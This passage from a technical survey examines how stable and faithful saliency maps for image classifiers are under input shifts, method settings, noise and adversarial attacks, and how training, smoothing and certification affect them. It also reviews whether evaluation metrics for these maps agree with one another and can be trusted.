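| Input gradient, guided backpropagation | None |
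| Gradient times input | Map changes |
| LRP | Map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | Map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | None |
| Pattern attribution | None |

SmoothGrad passes or fails along with the method it averages.

Gradient times input fails because it always gives pixels with the value zero a score of zero, and those pixels are the black background in the first network's input but the white strokes of the digit in the second's. The gradient $g$ is the same in both networks, so a manipulator can produce any desired map $s$ for one picture $x$ by choosing the shift $m = s/g - x$ wherever $g$ isn't zero. Kindermans and colleagues did this with a hand-drawn cat as the desired map.

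The black baseline works for Integrated Gradients because "black" means the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which moves with the shift. When the shift was a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, a uniform baseline no longer matched it, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. Among the methods that divide the output among the inputs, only pattern attribution, which adapts to how the data vary, still passed.

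Integrated Gradients would also pass this test if its baseline included the same checkerboard as the pictures. Its failure shows that a map depends on the chosen baseline, and that the same pixel values can represent different baselines after preprocessing. This is a risk when someone reuses code on differently scaled pictures, but it is a milder fault than random instability. Normalising the data removes a constant shift, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee reliable maps under other transformations.

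### Changing the method's own settings

A map can also change when the picture and the network stay the same, because most methods have settings that the user chooses. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen) varied these settings for 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks in the study classified correctly. The networks were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version of each.

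Occlusion maps depend on the patch size. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps because hiding a small part of the ball hardly affected the class score. For a ball only 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball. Choosing the right patch size requires knowing the size of the evidence, which is what the map is supposed to show.

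LIME hides random combinations of regions, and its maps often changed when only the random seed changed. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small area to blur that will sharply lower the class score. Its maps also often changed with the seed when the search started from a random mask.

Some settings affect the insertion score far more than others. Bansal and colleagues averaged the score over all pictures for each value of a setting and measured how much this average varied. For LIME, changing the number of regions caused 130 times as much variation as changing the seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, changing the number of search steps caused 74 times as much. These ratios depend on the ranges tested, which for the number of steps was 10 to 450.

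The random seed is easy to overlook because its effects on individual pictures largely cancel out when scores are averaged over a dataset. A method can therefore have a very reproducible average insertion score even though its map of any one picture depends on the seed. This matters to someone who wants to understand a single decision, because they see only that one map.

Evaluation scores also differ in how sensitive they are to small changes. Changing the occlusion patch by one pixel left the maps almost identical, as measured by SSIM. But the error in locating the object varied by about 10% of its average, probably because this measure uses a sharp cut-off to turn the map into a box.

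Adding more noisy copies to SmoothGrad unexpectedly made the maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 up to 1.4 times as similar to the gradient maps of the adversarially trained one. Guided backpropagation also raised the average similarity, from 0.239 to 0.377. Bansal and colleagues warn that cleaner maps may hide differences between networks. But both networks classified these pictures correctly and may rely on much of the same evidence, so some of the similarity could be real.

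### Natural and adversarial noise in medical images

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, compares ordinary image faults with an attack. It tests ten saliency methods and eight networks, four convolutional and four transformers, on skin lesion images, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The image faults are lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise, a grain caused by the sensor. The attack, a version of the top-$k$ attack described earlier, changes each pixel by at most 2 steps out of 255.

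The next table shows results for ResNet50 on skin lesions. The model's accuracy on clean pictures is 0.91. Distance is the $\ell_2$ distance between the maps. Lower distance and higher SSIM are better.

| Change | Accuracy | SSIM, Grad-CAM++ | SSIM, SmoothGrad | Distance, Grad-CAM++ | Distance, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 50.05 | 9.49 |
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 9.28 | 9.54 |
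| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 25.88 | 9.59 |
| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 25.33 | 9.60 |

Lowering the contrast hardly changed Grad-CAM++'s maps, but the attack changed them a lot. Stability under ordinary noise therefore doesn't protect a map from an attacker.

The SmoothGrad results are almost the same in every row even though the changes are very different, probably because SmoothGrad adds its own random noise. Two runs on the same unchanged picture would also give different maps unless they used the same seed, and the 0.62 may mostly reflect this. A useful control would be to compute each map twice for the unchanged picture and treat the similarity between the two maps as the upper limit.

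The two measures also produce different rankings for JPEG compression and speckle noise, where Grad-CAM++ ranks best on SSIM and SmoothGrad on distance. Grad-CAM++ maps have broad areas of high scores, so even a modest change can add up to a large distance. Scaling all maps to the same length, as Yeh and colleagues did, would reduce this effect.

JPEG compression lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, and speckle noise lowered it by 18. Many predictions must have changed, so a faithful map should change too. Lower contrast is the fairest of the three natural tests because it left accuracy nearly the same.

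For the transformers, the attack sometimes changed the maps less than ordinary noise did. On skin-lesion images, AttnLRP maps from a standard vision transformer had an SSIM of 0.95 after the attack, but 0.76 after JPEG compression and 0.72 after speckle noise. An attack searches only for the worst change within a size limit, and it may not find it.

### Whether a shift of a few pixels should count

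*Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) argues that saliency maps look more fragile than they are because the usual measures don't account for where pixels are. For example, top-$k$ intersection can fall to zero when a thin line in the map shifts by one pixel. The paper also criticises measuring only the top-ranked pixels, which tend to cluster in one small region even if several parts of the picture matter.

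They fix this by making the measures sensitive to location. For example, a top-ranked pixel can count as preserved if the other map has a top-ranked pixel within a small window around it. With a 3 × 3 window, the shifted line scores 100%.

This tolerance also makes unrelated maps match more often. If two sets of 1,000 pixels are chosen at random from a 224 × 224 picture, about 2% of the pixels in one set are also in the other. With a 3 × 3 window, about 17% have a match, and with a 7 × 7 window, about 63% do. A tolerant score therefore needs a random map's score for comparison.

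Repetto and colleagues have a measure with the same purpose, called convolution density agreement. It averages each map over 3 × 3 windows, scales the result to sum to 1 and computes

$$\rho = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(D_a \,\Vert\, D_b)$$

where $D_a$ and $D_b$ are the two resulting maps and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. After the attack on ResNet50, the gradient maps of skin lesions had an SSIM of only 0.29 but an agreement of 0.75. Repetto and colleagues conclude that the broader structure of these maps often survives.

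That conclusion depends on how much agreement would occur by chance. Suppose every pixel in two maps is drawn independently from a normal distribution, with negative values set to zero. The maps are unrelated, but the formula gives an agreement of about 0.92 because averaging makes both nearly even. Real gradient maps are less even, so their chance level is probably lower, but an agreement of 0.75 is still weak evidence of stability on its own.

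### Accounting for changes in the network's output

Kiourti and colleagues object instead to the choice of pictures, because pictures that look alike to people may not be alike to the network. In one of their examples, adding random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel to copies of a picture made the network misclassify about half of them. Increasing the limit to 0.06 raised the share to 85%.

Requiring the same label, as Agarwal and colleagues do, removes the misclassified copies but still allows large changes in confidence. For this reason, the score by Kiourti and colleagues described earlier, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), also limits the change in the logit $q_c$:

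$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\lVert M(x)-M(\tilde{x})\rVert_2\big], \qquad |q_c(x)-q_c(\tilde{x})| \le \delta,\;\; \lVert \tilde{x}-x\rVert_2 \le r$$

Relative output stability divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, so a large change in the map counts for less if the logits also changed a lot. OSR instead excludes pictures whose logit changed too much and treats the rest alike.

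The similar pictures come from the image generator described earlier, which must be trained separately for every picture, taking about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and three minutes for a chest X-ray. The printed training loss doesn't match the definition, because it is zero only once the logit has fallen by $\delta$ or more, so it pushes the logit away from its original value. The paper reports that the generated pictures stayed within the limit, so the printed loss may be a misprint.

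Besides CIFAR-10, Kiourti and colleagues compared accurate and inaccurate networks on MNIST and chest X-rays. The accuracies were 99.1% and 69.0% on MNIST, and 94.5% and 76.5% on the chest X-rays. On MNIST, SmoothGrad rose from second to first place in average sensitivity when they switched to the inaccurate network. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third place to last. As on CIFAR-10, OSR kept the same order for both networks.

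The ranking can change even if sensitivity is an unbiased measure. Some methods may really be less stable on a badly trained network, for example because its gradients are noisier, and a good score should reflect that. Someone explaining a particular network's decisions also needs to know how stable the maps are for that network, not how stable saliency methods are in general.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that how stable a saliency map should be depends on what it is for. A developer debugging a network wants to see every influence on its output, including background noise that matters in one picture but not in the next, so the map should be as unstable as the network. Someone using the network to learn about its subject, such as which signs indicate a disease, needs evidence that holds across similar pictures and may reasonably want a map more stable than the network.

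## Training and smoothing methods that make maps more stable

Researchers can make maps more stable by retraining the network so that its gradients vary less between similar images, or by smoothing the maps without changing the network.

Retraining produces a different network, and the new maps explain that network. Suppose a hospital's X-ray classifier relies on a scanner label in the corner of each image, and a retrained version ignores the label. The new maps correctly leave the corner blank, but they would mislead anyone who used them to check the original classifier. The hospital benefits from the more stable maps only if it switches to the new network.

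### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes every pixel of a training picture by up to $\varepsilon$ to raise the network's error $L$, then trains the weights $\theta$ on the altered picture:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, from March 2026, compares ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. A third version adds a feature-map smoothing block near the start of the network. The block blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights and adds the result to the originals. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The table shows results for gradient maps, averaged over 1,000 pictures per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. Sparsity (the Gini index) is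 zero if all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 if a single pixel has the whole score.

| Measure | Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Sparsity | CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Sparsity | ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Relative output stability (lower is better) | Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
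| Relative output stability (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Relative output stability (lower is better) | ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser. It also made them more stable, as measured by SSIM, under Gaussian noise that preserved the prediction. But relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, got worse on all three datasets.

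Feature-map smoothing undid about two thirds of this damage on Fashion-MNIST and most of it on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. The results also depended on the type of filter. On ImageNette, mean and median filters gave better scores (2.52 and 2.55) than the ordinary network. On Fashion-MNIST, both filters made Integrated Gradients maps less stable (10.18 and 11.94) than adversarial training alone did (9.19).

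The conflict between the two stability measures may come partly from how they are calculated. SSIM tends to be high for sparse maps because their blank areas match. Relative output stability makes sparse maps look less stable, because tiny changes count heavily where map values are near zero. It also divides by the change in the logits, which adversarial training tends to shrink. If noise changes one network's logits by 2 and another's by 1, the second network gets twice the score even if both maps change equally.

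Neither adversarial training nor smoothing consistently reduced faithfulness on ROAD, the removal test that fills gaps by interpolation. The score for gradient maps on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.20 to 0.23 with adversarial training and to 0.24 with smoothing. The score for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST fell from 0.32 to 0.31 with adversarial training and to 0.28 with smoothing.

The researchers also asked 65 graduate students whether the gradient maps made them trust the network's classification. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.02 for the ordinary networks, 3.08 for the adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with smoothing. However, the more trusted networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures from the two datasets in the survey. Their predictions were much harder to attack, but the students could not see that from the maps.

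### Why the maps become sparse

For small changes, an attacker who can move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ can raise the error by about

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Adversarial training acts much like a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which tends to produce a few large values rather than many small ones.

Suppose a linear classifier uses two pixels. The first differs by 2 between the classes and the second by 1, and the classifier's score has to differ by 2. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both achieve this. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, they can shift the score by $\varepsilon$ with the first set of weights and by $1.2\varepsilon$ with the second, so the sparse weights are safer. If the limit applies instead to the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares), the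 shifts are $\varepsilon$ and $0.89\varepsilon$, so the spread-out weights are safer.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They let the numbers of training examples and hidden units grow while $\varepsilon$ and the penalty on large weights shrink at suitable rates. Among the classifiers with the lowest possible expected error, training then approaches one that minimises

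$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|\right] + \alpha B(f)$$

where $B(f)$ measures how large the weights must be to represent the function $f$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training, which matches the usual version only for certain error functions. It doesn't cover deep networks.

Their experiments support the explanation. They trained networks with 4,096 hidden units to tell frogs from ships and measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradient:

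$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert g\rVert_1/\lVert g\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $d$ is the number of values in it. The index was about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 for the variant in the theorem. Penalising large weights alone had no effect. As the two-pixel example predicts, training a ResNet-18 against attacks with limited Euclidean length didn't make the maps sparser.

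Adversarially trained networks can produce sparse, clean-looking maps even for classes absent from the picture. For a photograph of a hummingbird, their maps for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" were also sparser and more structured than an ordinary network's. A clean map is therefore not a sign that the picture contains good evidence for the class.

### Training the map directly

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, train networks specifically for stable maps. Their method, ART, makes the gradient $g$ of the correct class resemble the picture. If every map is close to its picture, two similar pictures must have similar maps:

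$$\max_{\delta}\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert \;\le\; 2\max_{\delta}\lVert g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\rVert + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest allowed length of $\delta$. In practice, ART minimises the loss

$$\log\Big(1+e^{\,d(g^{y},\,x)\,-\,d(g^{r},\,x)}\Big)$$

where $d$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity, $y$ is the correct class and $r$ is the wrong class with the highest logit. At each step, ART finds a slightly altered picture that makes this loss large and trains on it, together with the usual classification error.

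Singh and colleagues attacked the Integrated Gradients maps of each network, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. The table shows the percentage of top-ranked pixels that stayed top-ranked.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.3 | 69.0 | 92.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 60.4 | 39.7 | 61.4 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 68.7 | 86.1 | 92.0 |
| Flower | 38.2 | 80.8 | 79.8 |

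On CIFAR-10, ART was also more accurate than adversarial training on unaltered images (89.8% against 87.3%), though its predictions were easier to attack. On SVHN, adversarial training made the top-ranked pixels much less stable, so a network with robust predictions doesn't always have robust maps.

The inequality also holds for other targets, so it doesn't show that the maps are faithful. Training that pulled every map towards the same drawing of the number 42 would also make the maps stable. ART's loss partly limits this problem because it requires the gradient of the correct class to resemble the input image more than the gradient of the wrong class does. Adding the same function to every logit therefore can't fully satisfy the loss.

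The paper also reports that boxes fitted to a ResNet-50's gradient maps located 82.7% of the birds with ART, against 50.2% with ordinary training. This is mainly evidence of plausibility, because a network may classify a bird by its beak or its surroundings.

Later work tries to avoid the extra computation that adversarial training requires. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, propose a training method called R2ET and measure the stability of the top-ranked pixels instead of the distance between whole maps.

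### Smoothing only the explanation

SmoothGrad leaves the network unchanged and averages the maps of noisy copies. In the invented car classifier, the logit for a picture without a tunnel is $10\max(L,R)$, with $L=1.00$ for the left stretch of road and $R=0.99$ for the right. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma=0.1$ reaches both activations independently, the average gradient for the left stretch is

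$$10\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{L-R}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) = 5.28$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The right stretch gets 4.72. Swapping the two activations changes the plain gradient by 14.1, but the smoothed map by only 0.8.

As in the earlier sine example, the smoothed map is less accurate for tiny changes but may be more useful for larger ones, because it shows that either stretch of road can support the decision.

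Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, treat the trade-off between robustness and faithfulness more generally. They prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model gets robust explanations without any extra step. For other models, they prove that composing the model with a kernel, a set of weights for averaging over nearby inputs, makes the explanations strictly more robust. As the title suggests, it also makes them less faithful. SmoothGrad is an example of this method, since its map is the gradient of a smoothed version of the network.

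Smoothing can also target a known source of noise. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) studied maps computed at hidden layers, where convolutions that move two pixels at a time leave a checkerboard pattern. Suppose such a convolution has a 2 × 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. The filter multiplies each pixel by only one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in each 2 × 2 block and 1 at the other three. Averaging the gradient with three copies, shifted by one pixel horizontally, vertically and diagonally, gives ½ everywhere.

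They applied this averaging either in the backward pass, which changes only the map, or in the forward pass, which changes the network. In another version, they replaced the convolutions with trained layers that avoid the pattern. The table shows average changes in DeepLIFT maps relative to those of the original network. Roughness is measured as total variation, the summed difference between neighbouring scores.

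| Version | Roughness | Insertion score (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward averaging | −13.9% | +0.8% | +16.2% |
| Replacement layers | −10.5% | +2.1% | +11.8% |
| Forward averaging | −17.2% | −7.0% | +44.2% |

All three versions made the deletion score worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that these convolutions make the original network depend on some pixels more than others. If so, the checkerboard is partly correct, and smoothing removes real information. Deletion also tends to favour scattered pixels, so the loss of faithfulness may be smaller than it looks. Forward averaging lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-34 from 73.3% to 53.3%, while the replacement layers kept it at 73.1%.

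### A mask that works on many noisy copies

RelEx, which Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, introduced, also leaves the network alone. It searches for one mask $m$ that preserves the class probability $f$ on $N$ noisy copies $x_i$ of the picture:

$$\min_m\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log f(m\odot x_i) + \lambda_1\sum_j m_j - \frac{\lambda_2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big(1-f((1-m)\odot x_i)\big)$$

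The second term keeps the mask small, and the third penalises evidence left outside it.

Lim and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50's predictions and tested whether saliency maps of the attacked images could recover the original class. Their relevance score combines how well the masked region preserves the class probability with how far removing it lowers that probability. Under the weakest attack, RelEx scored 0.94, SmoothGrad 0.18 and Grad-CAM 0.14.

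RelEx optimises nearly the same quantities as this score, so its lead is weak evidence of faithfulness. The attacked network no longer predicts the original class, so a mask that restores this class doesn't explain the network's current decision. The mask may also add evidence that wasn't in the picture, like the mask that turned a lizard into a limousine. This is a serious concern because, when Lim and colleagues took CIFAR-10 pictures of one class and generated masks for all ten classes, the masked pictures scored close to 1 for every class. They take this to mean that RelEx extracts whatever relevant evidence exists, but it seems unlikely that each picture contained strong evidence for all ten classes.

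The RelEx maps weren't unusually stable either. Their rank correlation before and after the attack was similar to that of other methods.

### Certified maps

Unlike experiments with attacks, randomised smoothing can rule out a stronger attack, up to a certain size of change to the picture. The evaluator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the picture, computes a map for each copy and combines the maps. The guarantee applies to the combined map, not to the original method's map.

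*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) certifies the overlap between the top-ranked pixels of two maps. Let $\bar h_i$ be the average score of pixel $i$ over the noisy copies, with all scores between 0 and 1. Pixel $i$ is certain to stay at least as high as pixel $j$ after any change to the picture of Euclidean length up to $\rho$ if

$$\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar h_j) \ge \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}$$

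An invented map with four pixels and $\sigma = 0.2$ shows how the guarantee works.

| Pixel | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score $\bar h$ | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| $\Phi^{-1}(\bar h)$ | 1.28 | 0.84 | 0.25 | −0.84 |

For $\rho = 0.05$, the required gap is 0.5, and the gap between B and C is 0.59, so A and B are certain to remain the top two pixels. For $\rho = 0.1$, the required gap is 1. B might fall below C, but the gap between A and C is 1.03, so A is certain to stay in the top two. The certified overlap is therefore 100% within a radius of 0.05 and at least 50% within 0.1.

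These figures hold for exact averages. In practice, the evaluator estimates the averages from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. The guarantee applies to the comparison between the estimated map of the original picture and the exact average maps of all pictures within the radius.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead certifies each pixel separately by treating the map as a segmentation, in which every pixel has a label. With two labels, such as "important" and "unimportant", a pixel that gets the same label in at least a share $p$ of noisy copies keeps it within the radius

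$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.32. A certificate for the whole map also has to account for the number of pixels. With 50,176 pixels and a 0.1% chance of error for each, about 50 certificates could be wrong.

A radius of 0.32 is small for a large photograph. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour picture by 2 steps out of 255 makes a change with a Euclidean length of about 3.04. Guaranteeing a pixel's label against that change would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1, the whole range from black to white, even if the pixel kept its label in 99.9% of the noisy copies. Few networks would recognise much in pictures with that much noise.

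A certificate also doesn't measure faithfulness. A method that draws the same disc for every picture has an unlimited radius. Because the guarantee covers every picture within the radius, a certified map can't change even where the network changes its decision or starts to rely on a different region, although a faithful map might have to.

### Comparing faithfulness between networks

Testing whether training for stability makes maps less faithful requires comparing maps from different networks, and the usual removal tests are unreliable for this. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, tested nine saliency methods on 12 networks, including five ordinary ones and their adversarially trained versions. The adversarially trained networks consistently did better on deletion and the ordinary ones on insertion.

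The likely reason is that the networks differ in confidence. For correctly classified pictures, the average class probability was 0.89 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the adversarially trained one. Across networks, average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average deletion score.

Suppose one network starts at a probability of 0.9 and another at 0.5, and removing or restoring pixels changes both by the same proportions. If the average probability is 20% of the starting value for deletion and 70% for insertion, the first network scores 0.18 and 0.63, and the second scores 0.10 and 0.35. The less confident network gets the better deletion score and the worse insertion score, even though the maps are equally good. Dividing each curve by its starting probability would remove this difference, but not differences in how the networks react to unfamiliar pictures.

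Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, found a similar conflict between saliency methods. On an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients ranked first of six methods on deletion and last on insertion, while Grad-CAM ranked last on deletion and first on insertion. (They computed Grad-CAM at the first convolutional layer instead of the usual last one.)

Their alternative test doesn't remove pixels. It repeatedly adds a scaled copy of the map $a$ to the picture and records how fast accuracy falls:

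$$x_{s+1} = x_s + 0.1\,a$$

A map counts as more faithful if it produces a faster fall. The study compared an ordinary network with one trained on noisy images and with a Bayesian network, which treats its weights as probability distributions. Only plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently beat random noise. Plain gradients did best on the Bayesian network, but the robust networks didn't have more faithful maps overall.

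The test favours gradients because, for a small step of fixed length, the gradient of the error is the direction that raises the error fastest. It also gives robust networks worse scores, because a network that resists small changes keeps its accuracy even if the map correctly shows which pixels matter. Nielsen and colleagues normalise the results by the effect of random noise, but a network can resist noise and a gradient step to different degrees. The fact that robust networks show no general advantage is therefore weak evidence that robustness does not affect faithfulness.

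Researchers who want to explain the original network can avoid much of this problem by running the removal test on that network. They would rank the pixels with the retrained network's map and with the original's own map, remove pixels from the same pictures according to each ranking, and measure the original network's output each time. Srinivas and Fleuret ran a similar test in the comparison described earlier, and the modified network's maps did better. A retrained network's map can be useful evidence about the original network, but only after it has passed such a test.

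## Whether the metrics agree, and a protocol for comparing methods

The scores in the earlier sections often rank the same saliency methods differently, so an evaluator needs to know which scores to trust. Without a true saliency map to compare against, evaluators can rarely check a score's validity (whether it measures what it should). They can more easily check its reliability (how consistent its results are). A score must be reliable to be valid, but reliability isn't enough, because a score can be consistently wrong.

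### Agreement between pictures

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their reliability measures from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. They treated each picture as an examiner who ranks the saliency methods, and checked whether the examiners agreed. The statistic for this is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

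Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means every picture gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues used one convolutional network and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They compared input gradients, gradient times input, SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP with only positive scores) and an edge detector. "Faithfulness" in the table is the correlation between each pixel's map score and the drop in class probability when that pixel alone is replaced. The AOPC values are for 100 replaced pixels.

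| Score | $\alpha$, average colour | $\alpha$, random colours |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 |

All of these are well below 0.65. Without the edge detector, which ranked more consistently than the others, the highest value fell to 0.37.

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that such rankings can be untrustworthy. This is clearly true for single pictures, but an average over many pictures can be reliable even when alpha is low. Suppose one of two methods does better on 60% of pictures. The methods' ranking would then differ between two random pictures 48% of the time, against 50% by chance, so alpha would be only 0.04. But over 10,000 pictures, the better method would almost certainly win more often. Alpha indicates how far to trust the overall winner on the next picture.

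### Agreement between scores

The average rankings also had problems. In MoRF order, gradient times input ranked first when pixels were replaced with the average colour, but SHAP ranked first when they were replaced with random colours. In LeRF order, the edge detector ranked first, although it doesn't use the network. It gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas removes little information.

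Negative scores also made gradient times input and SHAP do worse than a random order on LeRF, which removes the pixels with the most negative scores first. On the 1,600 pictures that the network classified with a confidence of at most 0.8, both methods did better than random.

Tomsett and colleagues correlated the different scores across images to see whether they measure the same thing. The correlation between faithfulness and MoRF ranged from 0.00 to 0.34 across the four saliency methods. Between MoRF and LeRF, it ranged from 0.16 for deep Taylor decomposition to 0.77 for SHAP. A high AOPC is good in MoRF order but bad in LeRF order, so the correlation of 0.77 means that SHAP's maps tended to do badly on one score when they did well on the other.

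A likely reason is that the network's confidence drops easily for some pictures, whichever pixels are replaced. This would raise both scores and explain why the MoRF scores of different methods tended to rise and fall together, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67. The symmetric relevance gain cancels much of this shared effect.

These results come from a single network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

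### A reliable score can measure the wrong thing

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, found higher reliability with a version of the grid test described earlier, in which two of the four photographs show the target class. They call its score precision. With eight saliency methods and a ResNet50, alpha was 0.71 on ImageNet photographs, 0.88 when the classes were cats and sports cars, and 0.25 when they were two similar breeds of mountain dog. With VGG11, a smaller network, the corresponding values were 0.56, 0.56 and 0.14. The ranking of the methods also depended on the network. LIME had the best average precision on ResNet50 but the fifth-best on VGG11.

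Fresz and colleagues also introduced a score called sensitivity, the positive share of a map's scores on the target photographs. On the mountain dogs, with the four methods that produce negative scores, its alpha was 0.98, compared with 0.24 for precision. This near-perfect agreement is probably weak evidence of accuracy, because a method that rarely gives negative scores gets a high sensitivity on every picture, wherever its positive scores fall. They found that one of the four, B-cos, produced hardly any negative scores.

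Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built a more general reliability check called MetaQuantus. It tests whether a score and its ranking of methods stay the same after a tiny change to the picture or the network's weights that keeps the predicted label, and whether the score gets worse after a severe change that alters the label. MetaQuantus averages four such results into a number between 0 and 1.

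On ImageNet, pixel flipping reached 0.70, but faithfulness correlation, which compares summed map scores with the effect of replacing random sets of pixels, reached only 0.48. After a tiny change, each of the three saliency methods kept its rank only about a third of the time, which is what random rankings would give. The random choice of pixel sets may partly explain this.

No score came close to 1, but the scale makes the results look worse than they are. One of the score's four components is an average p-value, which is about 0.5 when two sets of results differ only by chance. Even with ideal results on the other three components, a score would therefore typically reach only about 0.88.

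A measure of map complexity ranked the methods identically after every tiny change, even though it doesn't depend on how the network uses the picture. Hedström and colleagues therefore warn that reliability doesn't imply validity.

### Choosing the settings can mean choosing the winner

Removal tests have many settings, each with several accepted values in the literature. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) searched for the values that most favoured a chosen method. They varied the number of pixels replaced per step, what replaced them (two kinds of noise or a blur) and whether the maps were normalised, for 18 combinations in all. The table shows deletion scores (lower is better) on small chest X-rays.

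| Settings | LRP | Input gradient | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common choice | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour input gradients | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method can rank first, although two of the margins are small. On MNIST, replacing uniform noise with a blur moved LRP from last place to first. An evaluator can get the same result without cheating, by trying several settings and keeping the ones that seem to work.

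On 100 ImageNet photographs, input gradients ranked first whichever method the search was meant to favour. But LRP had a better average rank across all the settings, so it must have beaten input gradients in at least one. The search compares sums of scores instead of ranks, so it can miss settings in which the chosen method wins.

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. Across the four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and input gradients 0.41, where 0 is best. Averaging makes manipulation harder, but evaluators still have to choose which settings to include, and an unsuitable filling counts as much as a good one.

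### When conflicting results are both right

Some scores conflict because they test different claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write a range of tests in one form:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

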